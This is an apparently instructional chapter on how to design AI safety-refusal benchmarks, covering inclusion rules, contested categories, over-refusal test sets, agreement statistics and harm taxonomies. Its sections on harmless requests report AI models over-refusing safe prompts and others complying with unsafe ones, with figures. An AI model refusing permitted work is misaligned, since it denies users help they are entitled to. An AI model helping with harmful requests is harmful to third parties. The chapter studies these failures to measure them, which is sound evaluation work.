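After deciding what the score should represent, a benchmark designer needs to define "harmful requests" in writing. This inclusion rule can refer to a request's topic, the user's apparent intent, the harm a full answer could do, or a named policy or law. In three invented examples, one user asks what storage conditions make a common industrial chemical explosive, another asks for a fundraising email for a candidate in a local election, and a third asks whether to raise the dose of a blood-pressure medicine. None gives a reason for asking.

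| Criterion | Explosive chemical | Campaign email | Dose of medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | In, if explosives are on the list | In, if elections are on the list | In, if medicine is on the list |
| Apparent intent | Out | Out | Out |
| Harm of a full answer | Depends on how much detail the answer needs | Out, unless the email has to deceive | Out if the answer is right, in if it may be wrong |
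| Named policy or law | In, if the policy bans such instructions | In, if the policy bans campaign work | In, if the policy bans personal medical advice |

Including every request on a topic is the easiest rule to apply, but it admits requests that the assistant should answer. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) considers an assistant that should refuse targeted political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. A refusal benchmark that included every request on that topic would count a correct answer about polling hours as a failure.

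Intent is closer to what people mean by misuse, but whoever sorts the requests has to guess it from the wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares two requests for the same technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's model o3 answered one and refused the other, which sounded more malicious. A benchmark that selected requests by intent would include only the request that o3 refused, although a full answer to either would reveal the same facts. Yuan and colleagues also had a model label requests as benign, dual-use or malicious from the text alone, and found that the labels were fairly subjective and leaned towards "malicious".

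Most readers of a safety score care about how much harm a full answer would do. Judging that harm takes subject knowledge and a threshold. OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful facilitation", meaning that a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. The harm of a full answer works less well as a criterion for advice, where the danger comes from wrong answers. A correct answer about a drug dose helps the patient, so a rule has to specify whether "full answer" means an accurate answer or whatever the model is likely to produce.

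Designers who borrow from safety filters also have to rewrite definitions of outputs as definitions of requests. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) audits the categories of several filters and classes many of their definitions as being about output. Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, defines its category for specialised advice as responses that contain financial, medical or legal advice. Rewriting this as "requests that could lead to such a response" would include almost any request, since a model can volunteer medical advice when someone asks for a soup recipe. "Requests that nobody could fully answer without giving such advice" is much narrower.

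One advantage of relying on a named policy or law is that critics can look it up. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) sorts protein-design requests entirely by official lists and database labels, so anyone can repeat the sorting and get the same result. A request about a human protein with no biosecurity flag is benign. A request is borderline if the protein comes from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory (biosafety level 3) or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. It is dual-use if the organism is on the US list of select agents or requires the highest level of containment, or if the protein database labels the protein a toxin.

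But even a perfectly reproducible rule can draw the line in a debatable place. The lists describe organisms and proteins, while the rule has to sort requests. One item in the dual-use tier is a request for help designing a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which a scientist developing an antidote might also make. Weidener and colleagues describe their prompts as legitimate research prompts, so it isn't clearly right to refuse those in the top tier.

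### Writing the rule down

Most designers will need more than one criterion. Here is a draft that gives each a job:

A request belongs in the benchmark if a full and accurate answer would give practical help with an act that the named policy (version and date) forbids, or if the user states an intention to commit such an act. This judgment should rest on the text of the request alone. Requests for definitions, history, prevention or treatment don't belong unless answering them requires the same practical detail.

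The policy determines which acts count, and the harm criterion determines how much help is too much. The sorters consider intent only when the user states it, so they don't have to guess. They don't use topic to decide, though the designer will need it later to organise the items into categories.

The draft needs its last sentence because people sort requests badly when they are told only what to include. The annotation guidelines in *AEGIS* (2024), a project on moderating AI content, define sexual content but exclude medical and sex-education material. Without that exclusion, careful readers would disagree about whether a question about contraception counts.

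Under the draft rule, the campaign email is out unless the policy forbids campaign work, and the medicine question is out unless the policy forbids personal medical advice. The chemical request remains a boundary case because a warehouse manager must avoid the same conditions a bomb-maker wants, and sorters may disagree about whether a full answer gives the bomb-maker practical help.

### Requests that some developers allow

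SORRY-Bench includes requests on which policies differ. Xie and colleagues grouped its 44 categories into four domains. Hate speech has five categories, and assistance with crimes or torts (civil wrongs) has 19. "Potentially Inappropriate Topics" has 15, including advice on adult content and political campaigning, and "Potentially Unqualified Advice" has five, including medical, financial and legal advice. Together, the last two domains contain 20 of the 44 categories and 200 of the 440 items.

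Xie and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement, reporting that advice on adult content was appropriate under OpenAI's guidelines but not Anthropic's, and that Google's guidelines for Gemini flagged advice that might cause real-world harm if wrong. Some of the items are mild. In the sample item for medical advice, the user asks how to lower high blood pressure, and in the one for legal advice, the user asks for help drafting a lease on their own house.

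With so many contested items, the overall score is hard to interpret. Suppose one model declines every item on hate speech and crime and helps with all 200 contested items in the other two domains. It scores 200 out of 440, or 45 per cent. A second model gets the same score by declining every contested item and helping with 200 of the 240 items on hate speech and crime. For a developer whose policy permits the contested topics, the first model handles every item correctly, while the second gets 400 of the 440 wrong.

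Developers also change which requests they want their models to fulfil. Xie and colleagues found that most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rejected most requests for advice on adult content, while GPT-4o, from 2024, mostly fulfilled them. They link the change to the Model Spec, OpenAI's May 2024 statement of intended behaviour, which permitted discussion of adult topics. On a chart of fulfilment rates, following the new policy would look like a decline in safety.

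Laws also differ between countries. Xie and colleagues separated hate speech from the crimes because it can be a criminal offence in Germany, whereas the First Amendment often protects it in the United States. A rule that includes "illegal requests" therefore has to name the jurisdiction, or it will cover different requests in different countries.

One option is to include only requests that every policy forbids, so that nobody could dismiss a model's score by pointing to a different policy. The first version of the safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, leaned toward this approach. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) gave priority to hazards that met at least one of several criteria, the first being that the activity is "widely and internationally recognized" as illegal. It listed 13 hazards, tested seven, and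 left six for later, including specialised advice and sexual content.

But it is hard to establish what every policy forbids. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a line-by-line comparison of company and government policies, sorts 16 documents from nine AI companies into 13 sets, and only six of those sets explicitly discuss the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. A designer who included only requests that every policy forbids would have to leave this subject out. Yet a policy that doesn't mention a use doesn't necessarily allow it, and the comparison left out several large firms, including Microsoft and Amazon, because their policies were too general to analyse. Requiring unanimity would also let any one company shrink the benchmark by deleting a prohibition from its policy.

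The opposite course is to include whatever any policy forbids. The 2024 comparison collected 314 risk categories from the company documents and eight government policies, and *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) is a benchmark built on that list. Combining policies this way covers them thoroughly, but it also includes their worst clauses. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* warns that Chinese regulators' efforts to make companies avoid some of the listed risks, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship. A model that refused to discuss political opposition would score better on those items.

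Including the contested categories and reporting them separately seems better than leaving them out, because readers who need those results will have them and others can ignore them. MLCommons itself moved towards wider inclusion. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of its benchmark, which tests 12 hazards, including sexual content and specialised advice, and grades each hazard as well as the whole. Risks that depend on the situation have their own class, called "contextual" hazards.

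Separate reporting only works if the contested items stay out of the headline score. Helping with a medical request is a failure if the developer forbids medical advice and a success if the developer permits it, so the same response would lower one developer's score and raise another's. The benchmark should therefore report how often a model helps in each contested category ("helps with 80 per cent of requests for medical advice") and list the policies that forbid such advice, so that readers can decide whether the figure is good or bad.

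### Harmless requests near the line

Because SORRY-Bench can't detect over-refusal, Xie and colleagues recommend using other benchmarks alongside it. The usual choice is a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts for *XSTest*, an early and influential set, with 25 prompts of each of ten types. These include prompts that use a word with an innocent second meaning, ask for a definition, place violence in a video game, or ask for private details about fictional characters. They then changed each prompt as little as possible to make it clearly unsafe. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) becomes one about killing a person. In four of the types, each unsafe prompt is paired with two safe ones, so there are 200 unsafe prompts.

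The unsafe prompts show whether a model that rarely refuses safe requests also complies with unsafe ones. In the 2023 tests, one version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts. A Mistral model fully refused only 0.8 per cent, but it complied with even the most unsafe prompts. Röttger and colleagues say the unsafe prompts are mainly there to validate the findings and are not a comprehensive test of safety. A designer shouldn't use those 200 prompts as a refusal benchmark just because they come with the set.

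*OR-Bench* (2024) produced many more harmless requests, about 80,000, by having a language model rewrite harmful ones. When the model wrote only one rewrite of a request, it often changed little except a synonym, and the result was still harmful. Asking for several at once gave more variety, from requests close to the original to plainly innocent ones about video games or stage props. A set made this way also needs the inclusion rule, to check that every supposedly harmless request falls outside it.

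The wording of harmless requests can also reveal that they are harmless. *SSP-Bench* (2026) instructs its generator to write short, natural questions that use sensitive terms, without explaining, for example, that the question is for a thesis. Real users seldom justify their requests. If only the harmless items included a justification, a model could score well by detecting it.

Requests can resemble each other in topic or task as well as in wording. López-Ávila and colleagues made pairs of requests that share a political topic but differ in what the user wants done, and their test set has 1,539 requests on each side. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three requests that share a task but differ in the protein involved. A model that reacts to alarming words will fail on XSTest, but one that avoids politics altogether may pass XSTest and fail on the political pairs. It would therefore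 be sensible to choose neighbours that match the criteria in the inclusion rule.

### One population or two

One argument for putting harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them in a single population is that a tester who looks at only one kind can't tell where a model draws the line between them. The single score would be the share of requests that the model handles correctly.

As with sets A and B, though, the mix of items can decide which model scores higher. A model that refuses everything and one that complies with everything are both unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On XSTest's 450 prompts, the first is right 200 times, or 44 per cent, and the second is right 56 per cent of the time. On a set of 300 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the first would be right 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent.

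The errors also harm different people. Helping with a harmful request may injure a third party, while refusing a harmless one wastes the user's time or, if the question was medical, may harm their health. The neighbours are also unrepresentative of harmless requests, because they were chosen for being easy to mistake for harmful ones. A model that refuses 20 per cent of them may refuse almost nothing in ordinary use.

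For these reasons, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are better treated as a second population, with their own score published beside the first. QCRI, a computing research institute in Qatar, already runs OR-Bench as a separate test of over-refusal in its aiXamine service and reports the share of prompts a model accepts, overall and in each of ten categories.

The training experiments by López-Ávila and colleagues show why the two scores should be reported together. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse political persuasion. In the most heavily trained version, the average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26 to 0.14 per cent, but refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2 to 74 per cent. In a separate comparison, they added pairs of harmful and harmless requests to the training data. Refusals of the harmless requests in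 the test pairs fell from 32.94 to 4.16 per cent, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88 to 87.72 per cent.

Youden's J measures in one number how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses every request or none scores 0, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless requests. In the experiment with pairs, J rose from about 0.59 to 0.84.

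In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues calculated J for the models in their biology benchmark. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent on the same prompts. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 per cent lower than that of earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting dual-use requests. J measures how closely refusals follow the official lists, so it is only as useful as those lists. It also gives equal weight to a percentage point of over-refusal and a percentage point of harmful help, so it can't replace separate scores for the two.

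### When developers stop aiming for refusal

Many benchmarks select requests on the assumption that each has one right response, either help or refusal. In August 2025, OpenAI described a training method that does not rely on this assumption. Earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. Under the new method, which Yuan and colleagues call safe completion, the model learns to give as much help as the safety policy allows. It may answer in full, give a general answer without operational detail, or refuse and suggest an alternative.

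During training, each response receives a safety score, s, and a helpfulness score, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product, r = h × s. A detailed answer that seriously violates the policy gets no reward because s is 0. If a bare refusal and a safe overview both have s = 1, but hypothetical helpfulness scores of 0.1 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.1 and 0.6. Training therefore favors offering safe, useful information over simply refusing. OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal when a user clearly states an intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

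OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5 and compared that model's reasoning version with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5's rate of safe responses was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Because the two models differ in many other ways, a better test is OpenAI's comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training. In that comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about level on malicious ones, with a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal acts. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model, and they favoured the safe-completion model much more clearly on helpfulness. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, but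 the evidence is enough to show that major developers no longer want models to refuse every risky request.

A population of "requests that the model must refuse" shrinks under such a policy. It keeps openly malicious requests and those that nobody could safely answer even in part, but loses most dual-use requests, which may have the most serious consequences. In their collection guidelines, Xie and colleagues already tell contributors to avoid requests that a model could answer safely without refusing. That rule made sense when models could only help or refuse. If a model has learned to give the safe part of an answer, the rule would remove much of chemistry, biology and computer security from the benchmark.

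Suppose a benchmark has 30 malicious and 70 dual-use requests. A model gives harmful detail on 1 malicious request and 13 dual-use ones, offers a safe overview on 50 of the other dual-use requests, and refuses the rest. If the grader counts every response that isn't a refusal as a failure, the model fails on 64 per cent of requests. If the designer drops the dual-use requests, the model fails on 1 in 30, or about 3 per cent. If the designer keeps them and the grader counts only responses with harmful detail as failures, the model fails on 14 per cent, which is the figure that measures the danger.

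So the inclusion rule should refer to the harm of a full answer and leave open what the best response would be. The draft rule therefore doesn't use the word "refuse". "Declining" can then mean declining only the harmful part of a request, and the scoring rule has to specify which details would make help substantial. Graders need that anyway, because partial help is common. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 frontier models hedged but still helped with dual-use requests, which a simple count of refusals can't detect.

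### Stating what the benchmark leaves out

Designers also leave out some requests that their inclusion rule would admit. Readers need to know whether the reason is legal, practical or specific to the setting.

The law gives designers an obvious reason to leave out requests for child sexual abuse material. Possessing it is a crime in many countries, so a test that succeeded in getting a model to produce it could leave the tester holding something illegal. Some benchmarks still cover the broader subject. The first MLCommons version tested child sexual exploitation, and SORRY-Bench has a category for crimes against children that also covers trafficking, forced labour and abduction. A designer who takes legal advice may find that they need to exclude only requests for the material itself. In that case, saying that the benchmark "excludes child safety" would greatly overstate the omission.

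*RAG-Safety-Bench* is a good model of how to report exclusions. It tests retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a system looks up documents and passes them to the language model along with the user's question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, started from AILuminate's hazards, used Wikipedia as the source of documents, and dropped four kinds of request, giving a reason for each:

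| Excluded | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Wikipedia is public and presumably holds no private information |
| Direct generation of harmful content | The benchmark is about answering questions |
| Intellectual property | Wikipedia forbids users to upload copyrighted material without permission |
| Specialised advice | The category is often poorly defined and depends heavily on context |

The first three reasons define the population, so the score applies only to harmful questions that Wikipedia can answer. It doesn't cover, for example, a company that connects a model to personnel files full of private information, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser note that privacy may matter in other uses of RAG. The benchmark drops specialised advice because such requests are hard to define, which is a different kind of reason. People do ask systems of this sort medical and legal questions, so those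 requests belong to the population and leaving them out creates a gap in the benchmark.

A designer should say whether each excluded group of requests lies outside or inside the target population. If it lies outside, the designer has to narrow the claim. If it lies inside, the claim can stay as it is, but the score needs a warning that part of the population is untested, with a rough estimate of that part's size.

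It also helps to state what would bring excluded requests back in. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a safety filter whose categories follow the MLCommons standard. The filter leaves out elections and disinformation until the corresponding part of the standard is stable. A reader two years later can check whether that part has become stable.

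### Testing the rule on people

A rule that seems clear to its author may not be clear to anyone else. Having at least two people apply it independently to the same requests will show whether it is. They should see only the requests and the rule, because seeing how models responded would tempt them to sort by the response.

The requests for this test should be mostly boundary cases, including harmless neighbours. Here is an invented trial with 60 of them, 20 each about chemistry, campaigning and medicines:

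| | Sorter B: in | Sorter B: out |
|---|---|---|
| Sorter A: in | 18 | 14 |
| Sorter A: out | 4 | 24 |

The sorters agree on 42 of the 60, or 70 per cent. Some of that is luck, since two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each sorter says "in". Sorter A includes 32 of the 60 requests (53.3 per cent) and Sorter B includes 22 (36.7 per cent). By chance, they would both say "in" for 19.6 per cent of requests (0.533 × 0.367) and both say "out" for 29.6 per cent (0.467 × 0.633), so pₑ is about 0.49. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

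With more than two sorters, or with ordered labels such as "in", "borderline" and "out", Krippendorff's alpha is more convenient. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Weidener and colleagues cite 0.667 as the recommended minimum for even tentative conclusions. Alpha for the table above is about 0.40, so the rule needs more work.

Easy cases can hide disagreement between the sorters. Suppose the designer adds 440 blatantly harmful requests, and both sorters include them all. Agreement rises to 96 per cent and kappa to 0.71, although the sorters still disagree just as much about boundary cases. The figure for boundary cases is therefore the one to publish.

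Agreement about responses is no substitute for agreement about which requests to include, either. Röttger and colleagues report that annotators agreed on between 93.8 and 98.4 per cent of responses, depending on the model, and Xie and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.905 for six annotators. Both figures measure agreement on whether a response was a refusal. Annotators can all agree that a model helped someone draft a lease and still disagree about whether the request should have been in the benchmark.

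The next step is to read the disagreements. In the trial, 12 of the 18 are about medicines, and A included nearly all of those while B left them out. A was thinking of the harm from a wrong dose, while B assumed an accurate answer, as the draft rule specifies. The designer could add the sentence "Requests for medical advice are in only if the named policy forbids such advice; put them in the contested set." The sorters then need 60 new requests, because they have already discussed the old ones. Suppose this time both include 20 and both exclude 34, A alone includes 4, and B alone includes 2. Agreement is 90 per cent and kappa is 0.79. With only 60 requests, each kappa has a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

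Two sorters with the same training may agree because they make the same mistakes. At least one should know the subject, and if a rule depends on law, at least one should know the law in the relevant jurisdiction. A high kappa also doesn't mean the rule is good. Sorters would agree nearly perfectly on "include every request that mentions a chemical", but the resulting benchmark would be useless.

The sorters will still disagree about some requests after two or three rounds. The designer can keep these six or so in a separate list and report the score with and without them. If the two scores are close, the remaining disagreement hardly matters. The designer should settle the rule and the items, like the limits on the weights, before anyone tests a model, as Weidener and colleagues did with their prompts.

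## Dividing the requests into categories

After an inclusion rule determines which requests belong to the target population, the designer has to divide them into categories. The categories affect the weights, the number of items on each topic, and the rates that readers look up when the overall score doesn't answer their question. Two designers who include the same requests can therefore publish different results because they divided them differently.

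### What makes a taxonomy good

Two readers working separately should put the same request in the same category, and a category's name alone is rarely enough to ensure this. Ghosh and colleagues define each hazard in AILuminate by listing what a response may and may not contain. For example, a response about a person's reputation is unacceptable only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person. Damaging falsehoods about fictional characters, or about people who died at least 25 years ago, are acceptable. Most of SORRY-Bench's definitions are just a name and a few examples in brackets. Its fraud category lists phishing emails, and its financial-crimes category lists insider trading and tax fraud, so a reader has to guess where a fake investment scheme belongs.

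The two-sorter trial from the previous section works here too. A table with a row and a column for each category is more useful than kappa alone, because it shows which categories the sorters confuse. If they disagree on 15 requests out of 100, and 12 of those involve the same two categories, rewriting the boundary between those two will probably fix most of the disagreements.

Categories at the same level shouldn't overlap. SORRY-Bench has a category for violations involving personal information, but its harassment category includes invading people's privacy, and its hacking category includes "data privacy" violations. A request to find out somebody's private details could therefore fall under any of the three. AILuminate's definitions address one such overlap by putting hate-motivated violence under violent crimes and hate-motivated intimidation under nonviolent crimes, which leaves the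 hate category for content that demeans people.

Every request that the inclusion rule admits also needs a category. An "other" category guarantees this but is nearly useless to readers. It does little harm if it holds 1 per cent of the requests, but if it holds 20 per cent, the designer hasn't finished the taxonomy.

Requests within a category should be more alike than requests in different categories. Suppose that half the requests in "illegal activities" are about drugs and half are about piracy, and that a model fulfils 2 per cent of the drug requests and 42 per cent of the piracy requests. The category's fulfilment rate is then 22 per cent, which is far from the rate for either topic and will change if their proportions change.

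Dividing the category also makes the overall score more precise. With n items drawn at random from the whole population, the sampling variance of the score is f(1 − f)/n, where f is the overall rate. If the designer gives each category its proportional share of the n items instead, the variance falls by

Σ wₖ(fₖ − f)² / n

Dividing the requests into categories reduces the variance of the estimated overall rate by the variance of the category rates around the overall rate, divided by the number of items. In the example, with 100 items, the 95 per cent margin of error shrinks from about 8.1 percentage points to about 7.1. If drugs and piracy both had a rate of 22 per cent, the margin would not shrink.

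Sorting requests by how models respond to them would satisfy this last criterion perfectly, but the categories would then fit only those models. Xie and colleagues instead grouped their categories by the nature of the harm, developers' policies and the practice of earlier datasets, and cited test results as further support. Most of the models they tested helped with few or none of the requests about hate speech and crime, and differed much more on the contested topics. These results are reasonable evidence for the broad domains, but they come from models of 2024 and earlier and don't show whether the 44 finer categories are in the right places.

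### How SORRY-Bench arrived at 44 categories

Xie and colleagues began with the categories of ten earlier datasets, which had little in common. SimpleSafetyTests had five broad areas, including "illegal items" and "physical harm". MaliciousInstruct had narrow categories such as tax fraud and illegal drug use, and AdvBench had none. Only some datasets covered legal advice or political campaigning.

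In the first stage, they merged these lists and split categories that were vague or too broad. They replaced "illegal activities", which several datasets used, with fraud, animal-related crimes and other specific offences, partly because what is illegal depends on the country and the year.

The second stage tested the merged list on requests from the earlier datasets. GPT-4 sorted them into the new categories and put any that didn't fit into "Others". Four authors read everything in "Others", discussed it, and decided whether to add a category or subdivide an existing one. They repeated the stage until all four agreed that the list needed no more changes. The result was the 44 categories in four domains, two of which cover the contested topics discussed in the previous section.

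Sorting the old items also showed the imbalance that led SORRY-Bench to weight its categories equally. Fraud appeared about three times as often as self-harm (over three times according to the paper's abstract, nearly three according to its introduction). Personal information and animal-related crimes were rare too.

The audit is useful, but its ratios depend on the new categories. Xie and colleagues keep fraud separate from financial crimes. If they had merged the two, the gap between fraud and self-harm would have looked wider, with no change in the datasets. Item counts alone also can't show that a topic has too many items. If users asked for help with fraud three times as often as with self-harm, a ratio of three would be correct for a usage estimate.

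The procedure is a good test of whether the categories miss any requests, at least among the old items, but a weak test of whether they overlap. A request that fits two categories never reaches "Others", because the classifier can choose one of them. A request that fits no category well may not reach "Others" either if some category is broad enough to include it, and then none of the four reviewers sees it.

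A more basic problem is that a taxonomy refined on old benchmarks can have the same gaps as those benchmarks. If none of them included items on a topic, nothing on it will turn up in "Others". *AIR-Bench 2024* checked three benchmarks against 45 risk categories drawn from laws and company policies. HarmBench covered 12 of the 45, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32. All three lacked eight of the categories, including non-consensual nudity and discouraging people from voting.

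Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench using ten datasets, including HarmBench and HEx-PHI, and it has no separate category for non-consensual nudity. A request on that subject would probably be filed under explicit sexual content or sexual crimes and go unnoticed. Running the second stage again on material that nobody wrote for a benchmark, such as incident reports or a chat log, would address this.

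### Categories from law and company policy

The AIR-Bench team drew its categories from company and government policies instead of the old benchmarks. Its taxonomy, AIR 2024, is the list of 314 risks from the previous section. Researchers extracted the risks by hand and arranged them in four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. The four broadest categories are risks to systems and operations, content safety, society, and legal rights.

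For each of the 314 narrowest categories, language models and human editors wrote five to ten basic prompts, 1,873 in total. The team then added reworded versions, which brought the benchmark to 5,694 prompts.

The main advantage of this approach is that each category has a source. A critic who thinks a category is missing can check the documents for it, and a company can find the results for the rules that apply to it. Neither is possible with a list that a few researchers agreed on.

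However, legislators don't write regulations to divide requests evenly. Some of AIR 2024's narrowest categories come from combining two lists. Combining types of privacy violation with types of sensitive data gives 72 of the 314 categories, and combining discriminatory activities with protected characteristics gives another 60. If each category has roughly the same number of prompts and the designer reports a plain average, these privacy and discrimination categories will make up about 42 per cent of the score.

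Some rules also concern what an organisation does with an answer more than the answer itself. AIR-Bench has a category for automated decision-making, which worries regulators in the European Union, the United States and China. In one prompt, a bank's assistant has to decide whether a fictional customer should get a loan. Most of the 22 models decided without cautioning against relying on the decision. The danger comes from a bank that uses a chatbot to approve loans, though leaving out the caution may well be a failing. The draft inclusion rule from the previous section would admit the prompt only if the named policy forbids such decisions.

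### Categories from an industry standard

AILuminate's taxonomy came out of an open working group at MLCommons, which settled its design by consensus. It has 12 hazards in three groups:

| Physical | Nonphysical | Contextual |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Nonviolent crimes | Specialised advice |
| Sex-related crimes | Intellectual property | Sexual content |
| Child sexual exploitation | Defamation | |
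| Suicide and self-harm | Hate | |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Privacy | |

The AILuminate working group wanted a taxonomy simple enough for wide adoption, so the categories are broad. The nonviolent crimes category covers fraud, theft, drug offences, illegal firearms, threats and hacking, and makes up one twelfth of the prompts (8.3 per cent). SORRY-Bench divides much of the same material among at least six categories (harassment, property crimes, system intrusion, malware, fraud and financial crimes), which make up 13.6 per cent of its items. A developer who wants to know about hacking will learn little from AILuminate's grade for nonviolent crimes.

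Toloka, one supplier of the prompts, did divide each hazard into subcategories, according to its *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*. Its example puts murder under violent crimes and manslaughter under murder. In English and American law, however, murder and manslaughter are separate kinds of homicide. The error probably didn't harm the prompts, but it would matter if anyone published a rate for murder.

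The hazard definitions describe responses, as those of safety filters often do. Each prompt has a single hazard, but annotators mark a response as a violation if it is unacceptable under any of the 12 hazard definitions, without having to decide which. A slur in response to a fraud prompt, for example, counts as a violation for that prompt. A poor result on one hazard's prompts therefore doesn't prove that the model produced that kind of content.

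The list of hazards has been stable. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025), and by 2026 the assessment standard had reached version 1.4, still with 12 hazards. The scoring has changed more. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses the new standard to score responses for "legitimization" and "enablement", which the version 1.0 definitions seem to have combined in the phrase "enable, encourage, or endorse". Results for the same hazard may therefore not be comparable across versions of the standard.

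The MLCommons standard covers 12 hazards. Because it tests one message at a time, it leaves out hazards that appear only in longer conversations. MLCommons gives bias as an example, whereas AIR 2024 has dozens of categories for discrimination. Anyone who treats the 12 hazards as a complete list of harms will therefore omit some that MLCommons excluded because of its testing method.

Even an imperfect shared taxonomy is useful, because results from different benchmarks can then refer to the same categories. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, adopts the MLCommons categories for compatibility. It also reports that there is no full consensus on how to define safety categories and that many organisations still use their own. A designer with good reasons for using a different list can get some of the benefit by publishing a table that matches each fine-grained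 category to one MLCommons hazard, but this works only if no fine-grained category spans two hazards.

### Categories from an automated system

*SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of seven AI agents that builds a safety benchmark in four days without human intervention. One agent draws up the taxonomy. Zhu and colleagues first tried having language models list every area of safety and then generate subcategories, but the lists changed from one run to the next and missed parts of the subject.

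They therefore had the agent merge three existing taxonomies, those of SALAD-Bench, AIR-Bench and Do-Not-Answer. The merged taxonomy has 7 dimensions, 51 categories and 265 subcategories, and the finished benchmark has 23,446 prompts. The automation saves much labour, but people had already decided what counts as a risk. As with SORRY-Bench, a topic that all the source taxonomies omit will probably be missing from the merged one.

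Merging lists also makes overlap likely, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge some. Defamation appears under both "human rights", as slander against individuals, and "malicious use", where it typically concerns companies and other entities. Sorters who know this distinction can apply it, but a false story about a company and its director would fit both categories.

The human-rights dimension also contains privacy violations, self-injury, chatbots that pass for human, and a leftover category called "other types of rights". These requests seem to have too little in common for a single rate to be meaningful.

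Placing defamation under a different dimension changes the score because Zhu and colleagues average the rates of the seven dimensions, giving each the same weight regardless of its size. Human rights has 2,286 prompts and malicious use has 5,977, so a defamation prompt counts about 2.6 times as much under human rights as it would under malicious use.

### A request that fits two categories

An invented benchmark has 100 items on fraud and privacy. Sixty concern only fraud, and the model helps with 6 of them. Twenty concern only privacy, and it helps with 2. The other 20 ask for messages that pose as a bank in order to collect people's account details, and it helps with 12. These last items fit both categories, and the designer can treat them in several ways:

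| Treatment of the 20 shared items | Fraud | Privacy | Average of the category rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in fraud | 18 of 80, 22.5% | 2 of 20, 10% | 16.3% |
| All in privacy | 6 of 60, 10% | 14 of 40, 35% | 22.5% |
| Counted fully in both | 18 of 80, 22.5% | 14 of 40, 35% | 28.8% |
| Counted as half an item in each | 12 of 70, 17.1% | 8 of 30, 26.7% | 21.9% |
| In a third category of their own (60%) | 6 of 60, 10% | 2 of 20, 10% | 26.7% |

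The model's responses are the same in every row, but its developer would conclude from the first rule that it needs more training on fraud, and from the second that it needs more on privacy. The last row is the most informative because it shows that the model handles ordinary fraud and ordinary privacy requests equally well and fails mostly on requests that combine the two.

The model helps with 20 of the 100 items, so a plain average over items is 20 per cent whichever category the shared items go in, as long as each item counts once. The assignment rule can change the overall score only when the designer weights by category. Even then, weights proportional to each category's share of requests leave the score unchanged if they use the same assignment rule as the category rates. If this benchmark mirrors the population, the first rule gives weights of 80 and 20 per cent, the second gives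 60 and 40, and both produce a score of 20 per cent.

The overall figure can be wrong when the rates and the weights come from different teams. Suppose the benchmark's designer puts the shared items in fraud, but the analyst who measured the traffic put them in privacy. The calculation is then 0.6 × 22.5 + 0.4 × 10, or 17.5 per cent. If the two swap rules, it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 35, or 15 per cent. Both figures are too low, because the category whose rate includes the shared items gets a weight that excludes them.

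A request that fits more than one category belongs with the act that a full answer would most directly assist. A full answer to a request for a phishing message would be a deceptive message, so the request goes to fraud. This rule is firmer than telling sorters to choose the "main" category, since one may think of the lie and another of the stolen details. If the answer would assist two acts equally directly, the request can go to whichever category comes first in a published order, perhaps from most to least severe. The designer should also publish how many items needed the rule. Two items out of 100 can be left alone, but 20 probably need their own category.

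### Labels on several axes

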